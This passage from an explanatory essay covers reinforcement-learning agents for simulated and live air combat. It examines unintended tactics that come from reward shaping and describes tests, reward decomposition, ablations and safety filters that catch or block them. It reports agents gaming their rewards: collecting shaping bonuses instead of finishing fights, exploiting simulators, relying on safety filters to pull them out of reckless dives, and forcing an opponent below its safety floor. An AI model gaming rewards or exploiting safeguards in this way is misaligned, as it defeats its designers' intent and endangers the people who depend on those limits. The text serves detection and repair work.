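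The narrow margins in the final are evidence against the tactic. In the simulation, an aircraft with 12% of its health left can still win. A real aircraft hit by another fighter's gunfire for two seconds would probably be badly damaged or destroyed, so many of Falco's 16 wins might have ended with both aircraft lost. This objection doesn't apply to the fights against Banger, who never scored a hit, but those fights depended more on perfect information.

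The organisers were careful at first about what they had shown. In DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), Javorsek praised Falco's skill "in this limited environment". He told Fortune (2020) that pilots "never trust anything that's in simulation and modeling alone". In a slide in *Air Combat Simulation and Training* (2021), he made the stronger claim that the competition "proves AI outperforms human in aspects of air combat". The result supports that claim for aiming a simulated gun with perfect information.

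Later flights did not settle the question. In 2023, an AI agent flying the X-62A fought a human pilot in an F-16, with safety pilots on board. Freethink's *Watch the first AI vs. human dogfight using military jets* reports that the two aircraft built up to nose-to-nose engagements, coming as close as 2,000 feet. In the AlphaDogfight simulation, an attacker would have done only 16% of the available damage by that point.

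Both readings are therefore partly right. Pilots do have a blind spot for attacks from the front, and an agent without their habits found it. But Falco's success rate and how close it pressed its attacks depended on a gun that never missed when pointed correctly and on an exact view of the target, so neither result is likely to carry over to a real aircraft.

### Norms that experts leave unsaid

The Georgia Tech Research Institute, whose agent came sixth, had interviewed fighter pilots to learn how to win. The pilots stressed getting behind the opponent and staying there (GTRI, 2020), whereas Heron won by facing its opponents. Eric Squires, who helped lead the project, said that an interesting part of the work was turning what the pilots knew, or "what's in their minds", into equations. He also said that the simulation was a good place to show that AI can "exploit an environment", but that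 a gap remained between simulation and live flight.

The pilots' advice was sound for people who fly under training rules. Those rules prohibited head-on gun attacks, so the pilots had little reason to compare such attacks with a position behind the opponent, or to warn the researchers about them. A learning agent has no such limits unless someone builds them in. To find out about these limits, a designer has to ask pilots what they would never do and why, as well as what wins fights.

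The reasons matter because they apply in different circumstances. The 500-foot bubble protects crews in training, so an agent flying as a training opponent must observe it, but an uncrewed aircraft in combat may not need to. Debris is dangerous in both training and combat. An agent might give up a useful attack in war if it learned only that flying close is bad, and it would endanger a human training partner if it learned only the contest's scoring.

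An objective can also leave out the value of the agent's own aircraft. Aurora Flight Sciences, which came third, reduced the task's objective to "enemy health = 0" in slides by Hussain, Gaudio and colleagues (2021), *The intersection between Machine Learning & Guidance, Navigation, and Controls (GNC)*. By contrast, Bell told Sandboxx News (*AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight*) that Falco gave equal weight to damaging the opponent and limiting its own risk, and that it would take a 51% chance of a kill in a neutral head-on pass.

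Weighting kills and losses equally suits a contest in which a loss deducts one point. If losing the aircraft instead counts w times as much as a kill, and each pass destroys exactly one of the two aircraft, attacking is worthwhile only if the chance of a kill is above w / (1 + w). With w = 1, the threshold is 50%. With w = 10, which might suit a piloted aircraft, it is about 91%. Bell said that Heron could adjust the agent to give its own safety a higher priority, though he added that a tactic can frighten pilots and still be effective.

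An agent that lacks human pilots' norms can also cause trouble between allies. Darcey pointed out that a human pilot would not fly Falco's head-on passes. In a two-against-two fight, Falco might rely on its human wingman to make such a pass, and Darcey thought it would respond badly when the wingman didn't.

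## Testing for unintended tactics and repairing the reward

Designers can ask pilots what they would never do, but the answers won't cover everything, so designers will discover some missing norms only when a trained agent breaks them. The checks below are ordered roughly by how much extra work they require. The first use records that training already produces, while the last need thousands of new fights or whole new training runs.

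### Plotting the return beside the task score

At regular intervals during training, the designers freeze the policy, fly a fixed set of test fights, and plot the outcomes and lengths of the fights beside the shaped return. If the return keeps rising while the win rate levels off or falls, the agent has probably found a way to earn reward that the designers didn't intend. They can then use saved copies of the policy to compare fights from just before and just after the two curves diverge.

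In self-play, the return can hide a failure. In *ACE*, a thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, Greco trained two agents to fight each other in JSBSim with a zero-sum reward, in which one agent gains whatever the other loses. Neither agent landed a shot in ten test fights. The two returns add up to zero whether both agents fight well or neither does, so their average could not have revealed this failure. With a reward that was not zero-sum, the agents landed an average of 6.7 and 2.5 shots per fight, and 15 and 1.7 after a longer training run. Designers who use self-play therefore need a measure such as shots landed or wins against a fixed opponent.

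Training curves can be checked automatically. Besides flagging high reward with little success, Wang and colleagues flag cases where the success rate and the average reward are both below 0.1, because the shaping may be too weak to guide the agent. They chose these thresholds for small puzzles, so a dogfight would need its own.

### Logging each reward term

When the curves part, the designers need to know which reward term is responsible. Sun and Tan (2026), in *BVR Sim*, present an open-source simulation of combat beyond visual range that makes this easy to check. Its reward is a weighted sum,

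reward = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

with terms for such things as distance, altitude, missile launches, evasion, survival and the final result. The program can report each term separately at every step, and setting a weight to zero switches the term off.

Large terms make a plot of the total reward hard to read. In Greco's zero-sum reward, for example, an agent that crashes loses 5,000 points and the other gains 5,000, so the total mostly shows who crashed. For the longer run with the other reward, Greco plotted separate curves for the basic positional reward, the reward for having the opponent in the weapon's range and the reward for kills.

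The log should record the weighted reward terms, since the agent learns from those, and should separate wins, losses and draws. If a positional term is higher in draws than in wins, the agent may be collecting it instead of finishing the fight. The log alone can't confirm this, because an agent may earn a term without seeking it. For example, an agent that chases the opponent's tail will usually point at the opponent too, so it earns the terms for both.

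### Finding which term drives a choice

Reward decomposition records what the agent expects from each reward term, as well as what it receives. Saldiran, Hasanzade and colleagues at Cranfield University applied it to dogfighting in *Towards global explainability of artificial intelligence agent tactics in close air combat* (2024).

Their agent learns action values. The value Q(s, a) is the return that the agent expects if it takes action a in situation s and follows its policy afterwards. An ordinary agent of this type has one network that estimates Q for the whole reward. The Cranfield agent has three, one for each reward term:

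Q(s, a) = Q_track(s, a) + Q_adverse(s, a) + Q_distance(s, a)

Each network learns only from its own term. The agent adds the three values for each available action and takes the action with the highest total. During training, the updates for all three networks also use the action with the highest total as the next action, so the values are estimates for the same behaviour and can be added.

The simulation is two-dimensional, and the agent chooses among nine combinations of speed and heading changes. It trained against an opponent that moved at random. The track angle and the adverse angle each had a weight of 0.4, and distance had a weight of 0.2.

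In one example the opponent was ahead and within range, and the agent slowed down and turned right. Most of the predicted return for this action came from the two angles, which suggests that the agent chose it to stay behind the opponent and point at it. But the values for the other eight actions were nearly the same. Saldiran and colleagues had expected a much lower value for speeding up in the same turn, because speeding up would have put the agent in a more defensive position.

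Values like these change sharply between nearly identical moments, so they are hard to follow during a fight. The team therefore averaged them over regions that pilots recognise. The table shows which term made up the largest share of the expected return in one quadrant, with the aircraft 2,000 metres apart.

| Region | Largest term |
|---|---|
| Offensive | Track angle |
| Head-on | Track angle |
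| Defensive | Track angle |
| Neutral | Adverse angle |

The defensive result is surprising because one might expect a pilot under attack to care more about getting behind the opponent than about pointing at it. The two angle terms had the same weight, so the result also shows that equal weights don't ensure equal influence.

Comparing two mirror-image fights exposed a clearer fault. Both started 1,000 metres from a target flying straight. In the first, the agent turned left and closed in. In the second, it turned right but never got close. After 20 seconds, the distance network gave speeding up a higher value, but the total value was higher for slowing down, mainly because of the adverse angle. The researchers took this contradiction as a sign of a faulty policy, possibly caused by uneven training. A designer could find the asymmetry without decomposition by flying every test from both sides,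 but the decomposed values also indicate which term to examine.

However, a term with a small share of the expected return can still decide which action the agent takes. Suppose the track angle is worth 40 points whichever of two actions the agent takes, while the adverse angle is worth 10 with one action and 14 with the other. The track angle makes up at least 74% of the expected return, but the adverse angle decides the choice. Designers should therefore compare each term's value for the best action with its value for the next best. These values are the networks' estimates, and they may be wrong in situations the agent seldom met in training.

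The method needs a network that estimates returns. Soft actor-critic, the algorithm used to train Lockheed Martin's agent, has such networks, so a designer could probably split them in the same way.

### Choosing fights for experts to watch

Researchers can use metrics to find suspicious fights, but someone still has to watch them. BVR Sim can export its fights to Tacview, a program that replays flights in three dimensions. Greco also used Tacview and found it essential for judging whether trajectories were realistic.

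A few playbacks chosen for convenience will mostly show typical wins. The designers should use the logs to pick fights that are more likely to reveal a problem:

- defeats and draws with a high shaped return
- the longest and the shortest wins
- fights in which one reward term was far from its usual level
- wins in which the opponent crashed without being hit
- a random sample, since the other categories only cover problems that someone has thought of

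Experts should rate each fight before they learn who won, because a win can make a reckless manoeuvre look clever. If two experts rate the same fights separately, designers can compare the ratings to get some idea of how far to trust either one.

### Unfamiliar opponents and starting positions

An agent may have learned habits that only suit its training fights, as Dive and Chase showed. BVR Sim includes scripted opponents that fly straight, move at random, attack aggressively or keep their distance. Designers can leave one or two of these opponents out of training and use them only for tests. They can do the same with starting positions, such as a range of altitudes.

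Changing the aircraft is a harder test. Sun and Tan trained a policy on the F-16 alone and then had it fly four other aircraft without retraining. It won 45.5% of its fights on average once each aircraft had a flight controller tuned to it. A designer would compare this with the win rate on the F-16, since the win rate of a policy that was already mediocre there can't fall much further.

The most demanding opponent is another agent trained only to beat the frozen policy. It may find a weakness that random tests would miss, although its own tactics can also depend on quirks of the simulation.

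### Removing a term and retraining

The tests so far can suggest that a reward term is at fault. To find out what the term does, the designers have to remove it and retrain the agent. Setting its weight to zero after training changes nothing, because a trained policy doesn't use the reward when it flies.

BVR Sim keeps the reward weights in a configuration file, so each ablation leaves a record of exactly what changed. However, ablations require a lot of training. The reward for Lockheed Martin's Control Zone policy has six terms. Training three times with the full reward and three times with each term removed would require 21 runs, some of which could take a month.

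Repeated runs are necessary because training involves chance. In a puzzle with a key and a door, Wang and colleagues found that success rates had a standard deviation of 47.5 percentage points between different rewards written by a language model, but only 0.3 between training runs with the same reward. Variation between runs mattered more in simulated robots with continuous movements. Flying an aircraft is more like controlling these robots, so a single run with a term removed would be weak evidence of that term's effect.

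A designer who can't test the removal of every shaping term should start with the terms linked to the unintended tactic in the logs, and always include one agent trained without shaping. Some terms matter only in combination. If two terms encourage the same tactic, removing either one alone may not stop it.

### How many fights a test needs

Suppose two agents fly against the same opponent, and one wins 55% of its fights while the other wins 50%. The number of fights each agent needs to establish that difference is about

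n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true win rates. The figure 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence, which means that two equally good agents would appear to differ in only 5% of such tests. The figure 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With win rates of 0.55 and 0.5, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560 fights per agent.

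| True win rates | Fights needed per agent |
|---|---|
| 50% and 55% | about 1,560 |
| 50% and 60% | about 385 |
| 50% and 70% | about 90 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many fights. The 100 fights that Lockheed Martin's agents flew against each opponent were enough to reliably detect only gaps of about 20 percentage points or more. Greco's ten test fights are too few for almost any comparison, because an agent that wins eight out of ten may have a true win rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

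If the two agents can fight each other, about 780 fights that don't end in a draw are enough to distinguish a 55% win rate from an even match. This saves time, but an agent can beat one rival and still do worse against everyone else.

Running this many fights is practical in simulation. On one desktop computer, BVR Sim runs a fight between two aircraft about 104 times faster than real time, so 1,560 five-minute fights would take about 75 minutes.

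The fights have to differ, however, because repeating one from the same position produces an identical fight if neither the simulation nor the agents contain any randomness. Greco's tests used a single random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices) for every agent, which makes them easy to repeat but less informative about how the agents would do in other fights. An agent that designers picked as the best of many, like Lockheed Martin's Agent 9b, also needs to be tested in fights that weren't used to choose it.

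If a rare tactic occurs in a share p of all fights, the chance of not seeing it in 300 fights is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. So if the tactic never appears in 300 fights, the designers can be 95% confident only that it occurs in less than about 1% of fights like those. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 fights. The limit doesn't apply to other kinds of fight, since an opponent who knows how to provoke the tactic could cause it every time.

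### Matching the repair to the fault

Once the designers know what causes an unintended tactic, they can choose a repair that removes the cause. Each repair has a drawback and may give the agent a new unintended way to collect reward.

| Fault | Repair | Cost | Possible new exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent collects a bonus at every step instead of finishing | Pay the bonus once | The reward function needs a memory | The agent touches the rewarded position and leaves |
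| Winning stops the flow of reward | Add a reward for finishing | Large, rare rewards make learning less steady | The agent takes excessive risks to win |
| A hint for learning has changed the goal | Write the hint as a potential | It can't enforce a style | A wrong potential at the end of a fight rewards the wrong ending |
| Shaping helped at first but now holds the agent back | Fade it out during training | Someone has to choose the schedule | The agent drops good habits that only the shaping rewarded |
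| The agent breaks a rule that must always hold | Enforce the rule outside the reward | Some useful manoeuvres become impossible | The agent relies on the limit to save it |

To give a bonus only once, the reward function must record which bonuses it has already given. In Wang and colleagues' system, the function keeps a small record that lasts for one episode. The policy should observe this record too. Otherwise the same position earns a bonus at one moment and nothing at the next, with no difference that the agent can observe. Wang and colleagues point out that even a single bonus may change which course of action is best. For example, an agent with an easy shot might first fly behind its opponent to collect the bonus. If the designers give the bonus again each time the agent regains the position, the agent can collect more reward by letting the opponent escape and catching it again, much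 as the simulated bicycle did by riding in circles.

**A reward for finishing** has to be large, about 300 points for the Conservative Shooter by the earlier calculation. A reward that large may lead the agent to accept a head-on exchange or follow its opponent dangerously low, so the penalties for losing and for flying low need rechecking.

**Fading** means multiplying the shaping terms by a weight that falls from 1 to 0 during training, so the agent eventually learns only from the task's own reward. If the weight falls before the agent can win regularly, the original problem of rare rewards returns. Fading also removes any style that the designers wanted for its own sake. In soft actor-critic, the replay buffer still holds reward totals calculated with the old weights, so the agent keeps learning from shaping that the designers have switched off. If they store each reward term separately,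 they can recalculate the total whenever the weight changes.

Another option is to remove the faulty term altogether. In one of Wang and colleagues' puzzles, an agent had to get past lava. It succeeded 64% of the time without shaping, 38% with a reward that a language model wrote in one attempt, and 54% after up to three rounds of repair. The results varied widely between runs, so the gap between 64% and 54% is uncertain, but the repairs at best brought the agent back to its performance without shaping.

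In the same study, rewards did much worse when the language model revised them using only training figures, without the list of common faults. Starting afresh in four separate calls to the model gave results comparable to revising one reward, with the same total amount of training.

After any repair, the designers have to repeat every test, not just the one the agents failed. The StarCraft agents that could no longer exploit shields went on to exploit the simulator, and they would have passed a test for shield tactics.

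### Limits outside the reward

A penalty only reduces the reward for a forbidden action, so an agent may still take it if the gain is large enough. A separate program between the policy and the aircraft's controls can block the action regardless of the reward. Greco's simulation uses such filters to limit how far the controls can move in one step and to turn the aircraft back towards level flight if it rolls too far. Both agents have identical filters, since a difference could give one side an advantage.

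The simplest safety systems switch to a fixed backup manoeuvre when the aircraft reaches a limit, which often ends the task. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a gentler system called Guardrails. It needs a model of the aircraft, a limit such as a minimum altitude, and a backup manoeuvre such as a return to level flight. In flight it works as follows:

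1. It forecasts the path the aircraft would take if the backup manoeuvre began immediately.
2. It finds how close that path comes to breaking the limit, and whether the aircraft ends up in a condition that it can safely maintain.
3. It sets a number λ between 0 and 1 according to the remaining margin. At 0, the pilot's or agent's command passes unchanged. At 1, the backup manoeuvre replaces it. In between, the aircraft receives a blend of the two.

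The team tested Guardrails on the X-62A in 14 scenarios over five flights, with limits on altitude, g-forces and where the aircraft could fly. A human pilot, rather than a learned policy, flew the aircraft and in some cases deliberately tried to break the limits, but the system kept it within them every time. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) reports a test of a related method with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, in a simulation of the X-62A. The simulated aircraft also stayed within its limits after the researchers had tuned the method's filter.

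The mathematical guarantee depends on the model of the aircraft and covers only limits that someone has specified. A filter would keep an agent above the hard deck, but it could not stop the agent from prolonging a fight.

Limits can also create exploits. An agent that trains with a filter may learn to dive at full speed because the filter always pulls it up, and it would crash in an aircraft without one. A reward that ignores the filter's interventions does nothing to discourage this, so the designers should count the interventions and perhaps penalise them. An aircraft's opponent can also exploit its limits. The rule that made Han and colleagues' scripted opponent climb when it was below 1,000 metres was a safety limit, and the agent appears to have won by forcing the opponent below that height.

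### Norms and supervision on the X-62A

Ryan Hefron, who managed DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, said that the agents' early simulations contained no rules on how "not to break the airplane" by overloading its structure, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. The teams had to add such limits before the agents could fly a real aircraft. Johns Hopkins APL built training rules and safety protocols into the software that connected the agents to the aircraft.

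The agents flew with several safeguards in place. The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, describes a system of "safety trips", dating from the late 1990s, that monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental controls, steadies the aircraft and hands control to a human safety pilot. The pilot can also disconnect the agent at any time. The original flight control computer keeps running alongside the test software, according to Calspan's *X-62A Completes First Successful VSS Flight*.

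These layers let the team fly agents that nobody had proved safe. The Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, told The Air Current that every flight was "low risk", meaning no riskier than normal flying in an F-16. The layers also made testing faster. AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, reported that one team could change its agents after a flight and fly them again within hours.

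The team increased the difficulty in stages. In December 2022, the agents fought only simulated opponents, from varied starting conditions and with simulated weapons. In DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), Hefron reported no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", without specifying them. In September 2023, the agents fought a crewed F-16, first flying defensively, then offensively, and then in nose-to-nose passes.

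The programme disclosed more about safety than tactics. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the safety pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights. A speaker in a DARPA video, quoted in The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*, said the agents did not violate the training rules. In the AlphaDogfight Trials, by contrast, the finalists routinely broke the 500-foot limit. Shield AI, which had bought Heron Systems in 2021, was one of the companies that supplied agents.

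It is less clear what produced the change. The agents may have learned the rules through their rewards, or the software around them may have blocked violations. Automatic safety trips are separate from the pilots' switch, so they could have occurred even if the pilots never touched it. DARPA has not published the rewards, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Hefron declined to say who won the dogfights because the results were classified.

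The number of flights also limits what the clean record can prove. If the statement about training rules covers all 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, the true rate of violations could still be as high as 13% of flights, by the calculation for rare tactics. That calculation assumes the agent never changed, but the team reprogrammed its agents almost daily and changed more than 100,000 lines of code. The aircraft's tests also lacked adversaries that don't cooperate, according to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

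To study whether pilots trusted an agent to dogfight while they managed a wider battle, researchers flew the pilots in L-29 jet trainers with sensors that recorded their physical responses. Hefron told Aerospace America that flying with an agent was not very different from flying with a student, because an instructor doesn't always know what a student is thinking either.

James Valpiani, commandant of the Test Pilot School, said in the same 2024 video that the field was being held back because learned agents are hard to understand and verify, and that there was no civil or military route to certify them in flight-critical systems. Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that in April 2026 the school tested enhanced safety rules on the X-62A, which are meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users.
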